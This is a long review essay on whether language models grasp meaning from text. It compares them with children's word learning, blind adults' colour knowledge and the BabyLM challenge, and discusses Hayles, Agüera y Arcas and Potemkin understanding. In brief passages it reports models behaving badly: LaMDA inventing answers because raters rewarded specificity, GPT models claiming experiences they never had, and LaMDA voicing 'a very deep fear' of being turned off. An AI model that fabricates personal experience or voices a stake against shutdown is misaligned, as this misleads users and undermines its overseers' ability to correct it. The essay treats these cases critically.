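This explains how a model learns to use information about a scene when choosing a word. It does not answer Harnad's objection, because the notes are also text. In his terms, the model has learned to get from one dictionary entry to another. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the notes with vectors from an image model trained only on pictures. Those vectors carry information from light that a real book reflected, so this result is closer to the connection with the senses that Harnad wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still ask what makes the vectors refer to the book.

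### What training beyond text adds

Pictures give a model some relations that don't depend on anyone's choice of words, such as how similar two shades of red are. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on both pictures and text matched people's judgements better than models trained on text alone. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which they think depends on whether training selected states for tracking the world. People also take and choose the photographs, so the content of pictures still depends on human decisions, though less than the content of text does.

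Ratings add a standard other than what people usually write, but that standard is limited by what the judges know. Practice with feedback can add a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result depends on what the program does, however unusual the code may be as text. On the selection theory, this is probably the clearest way for a model to acquire states whose function is to track something outside language. Those states would mainly be about programs, files and websites, because models practise on those. Extending them to physical objects such as coconuts would be a much bigger step.

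Feedback on results can also weaken the connection between words and their ordinary meanings. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which models did better after training on steps that were invalid or even nonsensical. A sentence in these steps may therefore help the model reach the right answer even if the sentence's meaning plays no part.

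Some theories give this extra training no role. If a model's words borrow their reference from the community, they already refer before anyone shows the model a picture. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that training on human feedback works in much the same way as the training before it, so it doesn't provide the missing intentions. The extra training matters most to those who think reference comes from selection, and to those who think meaning is a matter of degree and expect each new source to add to it.

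Whichever theory is right, though, the extra training makes it hard to test claims about what models can learn from text alone. When a leading chatbot explains how to open a coconut, its answer may draw on text, pictures of coconuts or raters' preference for better explanations, and users cannot separate these influences. Even a new model trained only on text would be hard to interpret, because the internet now contains much writing by chatbots trained on people's ratings. A cleaner test would be to train four identical networks on text written before such chatbots existed, then add pictures to one, ratings to another and practice to a third, and compare them with the fourth, which gets no extra training.

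## How people learn meaning, and what the comparison shows

Children hear words while experiencing the world, unlike a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary. But they still have to work out what each word refers to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined hearing a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word might mean the rabbit, but *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* points out that it might also mean the field or the rabbit's colour. An infant's task is harder because speech has few pauses between words, people talk about things that aren't there, and many words don't name objects.

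### How a child learns a word

Children work out what a word refers to partly by keeping track of what is present when they hear it. If a child hears "ball" while looking at a ball and a dog, and later while looking at a ball and a shoe, only the ball was there both times. Linda Smith and Chen Yu found in 2008 that infants of 12 and 14 months could learn made-up words this way in under four minutes, although every presentation was ambiguous. Language models learn from similar statistics, but only about how words occur with other words.

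Children also choose what they look at. They crawl to a toy, pick it up and hold it so close that it hides most other things. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes an experiment in which infants wore eye trackers while they played. When they heard the name of a toy, they settled on one object rather than looking around at everything in view.

Adults make words easier to learn by naming what already interests the child. In a 1986 study, Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar taught new words to 17-month-olds. The children learned more when the adult named an object they were already paying attention to than when the adult tried to direct their attention to another one.

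By about 18 months, children can also follow the adult's attention. In experiments by Dare Baldwin in the early 1990s, an infant played with one new toy while the experimenter looked into a bucket at another and said a new word. Infants took the word as the name of the toy in the bucket, not the one they were looking at. In a later experiment, infants failed to learn a word from a speaker who was out of sight, even though they were looking at a new toy when they heard it. They seemed to need some sign that the speaker meant that toy.

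Interacting with a live person can help children learn even the sounds of a language. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American infants twelve sessions of play and reading with Mandarin speakers. The infants became better at telling apart two Mandarin consonants, while others who got the same material from a DVD or a sound recording did not. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from a person in the room or on a live video call, but not from a recording of a call with another child. Both the live call and the recording were on a screen, so the live call probably worked because the person responded to the children.

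Parents also correct children, but mostly about facts. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that when a girl said of her mother, "He a girl", the mother answered, "That's right." But parents objected to grammatical sentences that were false. Pretraining, by contrast, penalises unlikely wording rather than falsehood.

Finally, children want things from the people they talk to. Susan Goldin-Meadow and others studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign. These children invented gestures to ask for things and comment on them, so they had something to communicate before anyone had taught them a language. A language model begins training on other people's words without wanting anything itself.

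Bender and Koller used some of this research to answer people who compare a model's training with a child's listening. They were right that children don't learn a first language just by overhearing it. But the experiments show what helps children, and other learners may not need the same help. For example, an infant may learn nothing from a DVD because it doesn't hold the infant's attention. That problem doesn't arise for a language model, because the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights after every batch of text.

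### Hundreds of thousands of times as many words

The number of words a child hears varies greatly between families. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. In their 1995 book, they reported that children of professional parents heard an average of 2,153 words an hour, and children in families on welfare heard 616. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published automatic counts from 329 families, which averaged about 12,300 adult words a day.

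The table extends these rates to age ten, using 5,200 waking hours a year for the hourly rates. It compares the totals with the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger model, or 16.5 trillion words if each token counts as half a word.

| Basis of the estimate | Words heard by age ten | Model's words for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Risley, families on welfare | 32 million | 520,000 |
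| Gilkerson and colleagues, average | 45 million | 370,000 |
| Hart and Risley, professional families | 112 million | 150,000 |

If a child hears about 50 million words by age ten, the ratio is about 330,000 to one. Even reading a million words a year from age seven would add only 3 million, which would barely change the ratio.

The ratio makes the model look somewhat less efficient than it is. Much of the model's text goes into skills that few ten-year-olds have, such as writing software or summarising a contract in four languages. Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas the model's weights start out random. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. That may be enough to build a brain that quickly notices faces, voices and where people are looking, though it is far too little to store a library.

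If we count what children see, they take in more data than language models do. One of the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimates is that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. Over 52,000 waking hours, that is about 370 terabytes, nearly three times as much as 33 trillion tokens at four bytes each. But most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and blind children learn to talk without seeing any of it, so the amount of visual data can't explain why children need so few words.

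Models may need more words than children because they lack something that makes children efficient, such as a body, a better learning method or other people who respond. Or the extra text may make up for their lack of experience, since it contains reports of what millions of others have seen and done. Lupyan (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, goes some way towards the second explanation by asking whether language is a key ingredient in creating human-like intelligence, rather than just something an intelligent system learns to use. Both explanations could be right about different parts of meaning. The first predicts that supplying what models lack should help them learn from fewer words, while the second predicts that more text should improve even their knowledge of what things look and feel like.

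### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on amounts of text closer to what children get. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), its standard divisions limit the training text to fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is about twice the estimate for a ten-year-old. Models may go through their text up to ten times, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules set no limit on computation.

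One of the challenge's main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT, a model by Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier and David Samuel that did best in 2024, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words. When the test's creators gave the pairs to people, individuals chose the expected sentence about 89% of the time.

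GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, scoring about 58% where guessing would give 50%. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, a model should assign a higher probability to the piano now being on his right than on his left. The number of words a child encounters is thus nearly enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not things that most children know from moving around a room. People seldom mention where a piano ends up when they turn, so a model needs far more text to learn this.

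By the 2025 challenge, researchers had found better ways to use the text. The model that did best on language tasks after training on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Other researchers had combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. So part of the inefficiency comes from how models are trained, and researchers can reduce it without giving a model a body.

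Imitating how children learn has helped less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which presents child-sized collections of text in many languages, describes a study in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve the models' grammar in English, French or German. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to produce a communicative model. In the 2024 competition's division for models that also learned from pictures, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models.

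These failures are only weak evidence that children's circumstances don't matter, because the experiments didn't closely reproduce them. A captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a toy the child has just dropped. In the challenge's interaction division, a small model learns from a larger model's responses, but the larger model is not like a parent who wants the child to put on a shoe.

The challenge also looks at whether models learn words in the same order as children. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) explains that the official 2026 tests track how well a model predicts each word during training and compare this with when children learn the word. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen made a similar comparison in 2022 for over 600 words that young children learn. Word frequency mattered much more for the models than for children, and concreteness had a different effect. Even when a model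 and a child learn the same word, they have probably learned it in different ways. The evidence so far is mostly about English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 challenge also has a division for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

### Learning from a child's camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues came closer to a child's experience by training a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head. They used 61 hours of video from the child, known as S, with transcripts of what people said to him. The video comes from *SAYCam*, a collection for which three families filmed about two hours a week for roughly two years.

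One part of the network turned a video frame into a vector, and another did the same for the words spoken at about that time. Training made the vectors of matching frames and words more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. If "ball" was often spoken when a ball was in view, the vector for the word moved towards the vectors for pictures of balls. The network had no built-in rules about language. Its language part averaged the vectors of the words in each utterance, so it ignored their order.

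In the test, the network chose which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored only 66.7%, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in a child's cluttered surroundings.

*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) tested whether this depended on one child. Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from all three children and trained separate networks for each child. They tested each network on 41 categories from the child's own surroundings, then on photographs of 60 kinds of object against a white background.

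| Child whose video the network learned from | Child's own surroundings | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| S | 51% | 36–37% |
| Y | 49% | 28% |
| A | 43% | 30% |

All the scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, so the first result was not unique to S. But the networks did poorly with the new photographs, whereas a toddler who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a ball in a picture book. When Vong and Lake gave a network for S about 3.5 times as much of the same video data, its score on the original test rose only from 56.9% to 63.2%. Using a transformer instead of averaging the words made little difference.

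How well the speech matched the scene seemed to matter more. S's videos mostly show him playing with one parent, who talks about what they are doing. A's parents often talked to each other about other things. Vong and Lake used CLIP to estimate how well each frame matched the words, and found 9,320 good matches for S but only 3,223 for A. There was also more video of S, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of play. But it suggests that shared attention makes a recording more useful to a network, even one that can't follow anyone's gaze.

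The experiment therefore casts some doubt on the conclusion that learners need live company, since passive recordings contain enough information to connect common nouns with objects. But the child had turned towards things and the parent had named them, which made those connections much easier to learn. The tests also covered only concrete nouns. Vong and Lake explain that "run" and "jump" are harder to test because the frames that go with them are often blurred, and it's even less clear what a frame for "promise" would show.

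### What people born blind know about seeing

People blind from birth offer a different test, because they learn words for colour and sight without seeing. The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make such a person understand colour. Educators later used the word "verbalisms" for what they took to be blind people's empty talk about visual things.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman gave strong evidence against this in 1985. They studied a blind girl, Kelli, who held out her hands when asked to look at something. When asked to keep her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also knew that other people could perceive colours and that she couldn't. A blind adult explained that noticing something means not only seeing it but to "perceive it and understand it", and added that someone could sit in a rocking chair and never notice its colour.

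Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, measured such knowledge more precisely. They asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate the similarity in meaning of 2,041 pairs of verbs. Both groups distinguished a brief "peek" from a long "stare", and a steady "glow" from a sudden "flash". For verbs of seeing, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. For verbs of touch and sound, the blind participants agreed with one another more than the sighted participants did, probably because blind people rely more on those senses.

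Blind and sighted people differ more clearly on colours. Some blind people arrange colour words in the same circle as sighted people do, with orange between red and yellow, but others arrange them quite differently. People also learn less obvious associations from language. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found the same tendency, though weaker, among people who had been blind from an early age.

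The simplest explanation is that blind people remember what others tell them, for example that elephants are grey. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this by asking 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their groups, using an index that rises when people agree on a few words.

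| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, even though colour was the easiest feature to describe. If they had learned mainly from descriptions, they should have agreed most about it. Their answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, they thought bats had the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inferences work less well for colour, because knowing that a polar bear is a bear doesn't help anyone guess that it is white.

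The same researchers later studied colour in more detail. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, and were less sure about two books. They also reasoned the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island. Marina Bedny says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys "in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

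Language models seem to have the opposite strengths. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, a 2025 paper from the same laboratory, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues note that GPT-4 describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, as sighted people would. A model trained on enough text can learn facts about colour that a blind person may never have heard or may have forgotten. This is the best evidence that more text makes up for missing experience.

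They also asked how many colours an object was likely to have. The 60 objects came in similarly shaped pairs, such as a fairy-tale book, whose colours help attract children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need many. They compared 19 blind and 59 sighted people with a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained exclusively on text, although OpenAI had also tuned it on people's ratings.

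| Comparison | Correlation across all objects | Correlation of the differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as colours that grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", an experience it can't have had. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 worked out what colours are for or relied on its much larger memory. In the last column, GPT-4 looks closer to blind people than to sighted people, but with only 30 pairs this could partly be chance.

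*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* extends the comparison beyond sight and finds that a good deal of sensory knowledge can be recovered from text. It also finds that GPT-4 categorised the same colours differently when asked in Russian than when asked in English.

Blind people are still a poor stand-in for a text-only model. They can touch a banana, hear a ball bounce and walk around a piano. They know from hearing what it is to perceive something at a distance, and from touch what it is to examine something closely, which gives them a starting point for "glance" and "stare" that no text-only model has. They have also grown up with people who respond to them, and they have heard only millions of words, far fewer than a large language model is trained on. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned the word "water" when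 her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other. The studies show only that people can learn meaning without one important sense, which leaves open whether anyone could learn it without any senses at all.

### Ratings, brains and larger models

Testing models on many kinds of meaning gives a better idea of what text leaves out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained on language alone came close to people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor features, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or to moving the hands.

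In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (June 2026) examined how this changes with model size and whether it has any counterpart in the brain. They had 20 people and five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, time, emotion and animacy (how far a word relates to living things and what they do). Larger models' ratings were generally more like people's, including those for perception and movement, but there was no reliable improvement for emotion or animacy.

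The words came from eight stories. One speaker told them while a scanner measured the magnetic fields produced by the speaker's brain, and 22 listeners later heard the recording in the scanner. Hong and colleagues used the word ratings to find activity in the speaker's brain that varied with each dimension, then tested how well that activity predicted the listeners' brain activity. The comparison with brains is indirect because it uses the models' answers about words, not their internal activity.

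Ratings from all five models, even GPT-3.5, predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as human ratings did, so this measure is little help in judging how human-like a model's grasp of meaning is. The ratings differed in which brain activity each dimension helped to predict. Larger models' predictions overlapped more with those from human ratings for eight of the ten dimensions, but not for emotion or causality. Animacy was among the eight, but its pattern across brain regions remained further from the human one than that of any other dimension.

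Hong and colleagues suggest that emotion and animacy depend on bodily and social experience that text doesn't provide. That may be right, but larger models may instead have shown no improvement in emotion ratings because they had little room to improve. Other studies have found that models already rate the pleasantness of words much as people do.

The scoring may also partly explain the brain result for emotion. The researchers converted emotion ratings from a scale of −6 to 6 into one of 1 to 7, so a neutral word got about 4, while moments without a rated word got 0. Because most of the words were nearly neutral, the emotion scores would mainly have reflected when a word was spoken. The ranking of the models by size is also uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published their sizes and the order relies on outside estimates. The models also differ in training, and some learned from pictures,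 so text alone may not explain the improvement in perception.

Training on more text seems to teach models grammar, commonly stated facts, and many connections between things, including why some things look the way they do. It also brings models closer to people on some sensory knowledge, but they still differ most from people on words whose meaning depends on sensation or movement. The evidence on emotion and animacy is too mixed to say whether more text would help. No experiment discussed here suggests that text gives a model anything like a child's wish to get a toy or share a discovery.

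Knowing how words relate to each other also doesn't enable a learner to recognise what they stand for. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India who had been blind from birth and had just gained sight through surgery. They could match shapes by touch alone or by sight alone, but when they felt a shape and then had to pick it out by sight from two, their results were close to chance. Those the researchers retested did much better within days. A learner who already knows a great deal about the world may need only a little experience of a new sense to connect it with the other senses.

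## Whether models understand in a way of their own

Comparing models with children or blind adults makes human understanding the standard, so anything a model does differently counts as a shortfall. In *Inside the Mind of an AI*, Hayles (2022) instead asked what the world would be like for something that had met it only in text. She wanted a middle position between saying that GPT-3 understood everything about meaning and that it understood nothing.

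### Knowing human life from outside

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species senses it. A bat's Umwelt is full of echoes. Zoologists can learn a great deal about it, but only from outside, because they can't hunt by echo themselves. Hayles thinks language models now know the human Umwelt from outside in the same way. Only humans had described human life before, so she hopes models will show people things about themselves that they have missed.

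A model has a network of correlations instead of lived experience. The vectors for "grapes" and "purple" are related in roughly the same way as those for "cherries" and "red", which reflects how human eyes sort colours. Such networks join into larger ones than any person could build by hand. Words for kinship, for instance, connect with words for rank and government. The model can then draw inferences that its training texts imply but never state. Hayles compares the result to know-how. GPT-3 could imitate a style that nobody had defined for it, and a style conveys attitudes. Sir Philip Sidney's ornate prose suggests courtly leisure, while the plain style of the early Royal Society suggests a concern with facts.

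Hayles concludes that a model's texts have meaning within its own "world-horizon", her translation of *Umwelt*, and that this meaning may differ from what a human reader would find in the same words. To support the claim that models are cognitive systems, she later proposed five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. These exclude reflexes, such as that of a frog without a brain that wipes acid off its belly. They include sensitive plants, which stop folding their leaves after being dropped enough times without harm. A language model meets the criteria if reading text counts as sensing. But a plant can meet them too, and understanding a sentence requires much more, so this argument establishes much less than the one about networks.

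Hayles calls the weakness of knowing life from outside a "systemic fragility of reference". GPT-3 connected the word "tree" with bark, leaves and roots but had no contact with any tree, and she expected this to show within a couple of paragraphs of almost anything it wrote. In one widely shared example, GPT-3 said it was a cold, calculating machine without consciousness or feelings, yet claimed to be replying only to defend its honour. In another, it began a joke about a cat using a search engine but ended by revealing that the cat was a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a horror story.

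### Reading Henry James with ChatGPT

In October 2024 Hayles tried a harder test, discussing Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896) over several sessions with ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model. In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells the narrator, a young critic, that a hidden idea runs through all of Vereker's books. A rival critic, George Corvick, works it out but dies before publishing it, and neither the narrator nor the reader ever learns what it is. Critics have never agreed on what the story means.

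ChatGPT got simple facts about the story wrong. In one session it gave the novelist's name, Hugh Vereker, to the young critic and described the novelist as nameless. Hayles suspects that critics' habit of calling the narrator "unnamed" had led the model to mishandle all the names, but she had no way to check. When she asked why Corvick succeeds, ChatGPT credited his "fresh perspective and an open mind". She found little support for this in the story and thought the model had applied a general lesson from elsewhere.

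Other answers impressed Hayles. When she asked what the story shows about the human sense of self, ChatGPT pointed out that the narrator's self-esteem depends on other people's opinions, and that he wrongly assumes the man who later married Corvick's wife must know the secret. Hayles would have given a student an A for this answer. She also asked ChatGPT whether its own texts had hidden meanings, and it replied that any such meaning would come from the reader's interpretation.

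The errors are better evidence than the successes, since anyone can check a name against the book. The praise depends on the judgment of a sympathetic expert, who may be supplying some of the depth, and the web has plenty of criticism of this story for a model to draw on. A fairer test would use an unpublished story and questions its author answered in advance.

Much of this is out of date. Current models rarely mix up the characters in a famous story, and they can keep a long argument consistent. Hayles also wrote that a model forgets each session when it ends, but many chatbots now keep notes on earlier conversations. Her claim that models have "no model of the world, only a model of language" was already doubtful when she made it, since researchers had found representations of places and dates in Llama 2 that affected its answers.

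The outside position still applies to current models. In a book co-written with GPT-3, the human author mentioned living among trees, and the program answered that it too saw foxes, raccoons and deer. A current model would be less likely to make this mistake, mainly because developers have trained it not to claim a life it doesn't have, but that training doesn't give it any experience of deer.

### A definition with a history

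Hayles draws on the philosopher Tobias Rees, who answered Bender and Koller in a 2022 essay, *Non-Human Words*. In Hayles's summary, Rees traces how ideas about words and meaning have changed. Classical thinkers identified words with a divine order. In the Renaissance, people began to think they could examine reality apart from language. The Enlightenment tied meaning to what goes on inside an individual, and by the early twentieth century people had come to see language as a way of giving meaning to a world that had none of its own. Rees concludes that the view of meaning behind Bender's argument is a "historically contingent concept", and a fairly recent one. He thinks GPT-3 may be pushing people towards a different view.

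The history shows that a definition of meaning is a choice and that earlier thinkers had serious reasons for choosing differently, but that doesn't make the recent choice wrong. The concept of temperature has also changed over time, and the modern one is better than its predecessors. To defend a new concept of meaning, Rees would need to show that it explains something the existing one can't.

### Real and fake understanding

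The boldest claim that models understand comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice-president at Google, who wrote in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". A sceptic who grants that a model gives all the right answers but insists that it doesn't really understand is making a claim that no observation could refute. Agüera y Arcas suggests that people stop talking about fake understanding until someone can tell it from the real kind.

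His evidence was a series of conversations with LaMDA, Google's chatbot. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke. LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. A program that always chose the more fragile object would pass both tests, so these examples are weaker than they look. A better test would include a plastic bottle and a glass bowling ball.

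Agüera y Arcas acknowledged LaMDA's faults. He wrote that it named Crete as its favourite island because raters had rewarded sensible and specific answers, which in effect encouraged it to make things up. But he also compared its talk of smells with an essay by Helen Keller, who associated pink with a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. Both had learned about a sense they lacked from other people's words. Unlike LaMDA, which could connect smells only to more words, Keller could connect colours to things she had felt, such as cheeks and breezes.

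Agüera y Arcas is right that a distinction with no observable consequences is useless to science, but real and fake understanding can differ in ways that researchers can observe. Two systems that give the same answers to one set of questions may still work differently inside, and they may give different answers when the questions change.

### An empty glove

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, accept much of what Hayles says but draw the opposite conclusion. They reject the sharp division between form and meaning, and they agree that part of what people mean shows up in the statistics of what they write. They explain that speakers seldom begin with a finished thought. Stock phrases and familiar turns of argument help form the thought, and each word narrows what can sensibly follow. In their view, a model has learned patterns that living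 people shaped over centuries, so readers think there is understanding behind its text when there is none.

They illustrate this with an answer to a survey about the pandemic, generated by GPT-3, that describes growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus and reads like a typical participant's. A Google engineer took LaMDA's statement that it had "a very deep fear" of being turned off as a sign of sentience. Durt and colleagues point out that computers have pleaded for their lives in fiction at least since HAL in the film *2001*. Their explanation is much better than his. Text about feelings is so common and repetitive that a model can produce it convincingly whether or not it feels anything.

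The idea that models recombine patterns inherited from people who understood them is less convincing as a general account. Children also inherit patterns from people who understood them, so inheriting a pattern doesn't show a lack of understanding. Durt and colleagues compare a model's output to a collage made from pieces of other works. But someone who cut up mathematics papers and rearranged the pieces would almost never get a valid new proof, and OpenAI's models have proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991. To choose the right pieces, a system needs some grasp of how they fit together, which the recombination account doesn't explain.

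### Whether understanding requires consciousness

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires understanding, and that understanding requires awareness. If so, a model without consciousness understands nothing, however well it performs. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, reply that this conflates structural meaning, which is the organisation of concepts and their relations, with phenomenal access, which is what it is like to grasp them. They argue that a system can work with structural meaning without having phenomenal access.

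One of their examples is the concept of a group in algebra, which goes back to Évariste Galois. Its definition implied many facts about groups that no one had yet thought of. For instance, in any group with a prime number of members, a single member generates all the others. This was true before anyone noticed it, so the structure doesn't depend on someone experiencing it. But this argument is about groups, and it is less clear what it shows about understanding. An algebra textbook contains the same structure and understands nothing. The question of understanding arises only when something uses the structure flexibly.

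The Sassoli de Bianchis also discuss Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she sees red, they say, she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood. Many philosophers would dispute this. Mary was also conscious all along, so her case can't show that a system could understand colour without any consciousness. The Sassoli de Bianchis also observe that words often come to people before any deliberate choice. This shows that a good deal of skilled language use needs little conscious control, but these people are conscious too, so it can't show that understanding is possible without consciousness.

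They have a better reply to the charge that a model's meanings are only borrowed. Human contact with the world is also indirect, because it comes through sense organs and other people's teaching, and they suggest that writers act as a model's distributed sense organs. The comparison is only partly right, because writers choose what to mention and leave out what everyone can see, while an eye passes on whatever is in front of it. They also point out that texts by people and by models share statistical patterns resembling those of quantum physics. This adds little support, since a program trained to imitate human text would share its statistics whether or not it understood the text.

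In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest why people's intuitions about this differ. Much depends on what is being understood. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" is talking about an experience, which a dictionary can't provide. Understanding someone's grief may also require some idea of how grief feels. Understanding a contract or the rule for adding fractions doesn't seem to require a comparable experience, but consciousness may add something even there. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth may still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

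No accepted test for consciousness exists, so anyone who thinks all understanding requires it can't find out whether a model meets that requirement. Penrose may still be right, but the rest of the dispute has to proceed without an answer to whether models are conscious.

### What would count as understanding

Chen and colleagues recommend replacing the question "Do models understand?" with "Does system S understand target T?" The system might be a trained model alone, the model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. The target might be English grammar or one patient's anxiety.

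They then imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times. EQUATION uses Newton's formula:

d = ½ g t²

With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, EQUATION gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. Because it ignores air resistance, it might be right 76% of the time on a test that uses only LOOK-UP's stored times, while LOOK-UP might be right 83% of the time. Someone who equates understanding with test performance has to rate LOOK-UP higher. But LOOK-UP has no entry for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres.

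On what the review calls a model-based account, EQUATION understands more because it contains a representation of how distance depends on time. On an ability-based account, it understands more because it can deal with new cases. Proponents of either account can also require that the system have a certain history, such as contact with real falling objects, or certain experiences. Two researchers may therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree on whether it understands anxiety, because one points to features of anxiety among its internal representations and the other objects that it has never been anxious.

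Hayles's thesis becomes testable once we specify what models are supposed to understand and which account of understanding the thesis relies on. "The human lifeworld" is too large a subject to test. A smaller claim would be that models grasp some subject effectively, but that their grasp is organised differently from people's. On a model-based account, this predicts internal structures that work well but don't match human concepts. On an ability-based account, it predicts a stable pattern of successes and failures that no person would show.

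Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer made a similar proposal in 2023 in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They suggested that people understand through compact concepts, often of causes, that they can learn from a few cases. Enormous systems of statistical correlation might understand in a different way, with its own strengths and limits. They expected these systems to do best where a great deal of knowledge has been recorded, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce but causes are clear. The recent proofs fit this division poorly, because nobody had recorded a solution for the models to draw on. The general proposal could still be right, but it needs a better account of what each way of understanding is good at.

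### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that people wouldn't make. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

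Formally, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that labels every relevant text as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and f\* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if f\* is the only human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of S. A model that agrees with f\* on the keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else has "Potemkin understanding", named after the legend of villages that were only façades.

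The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged about 27% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then answered that the word didn't rhyme.

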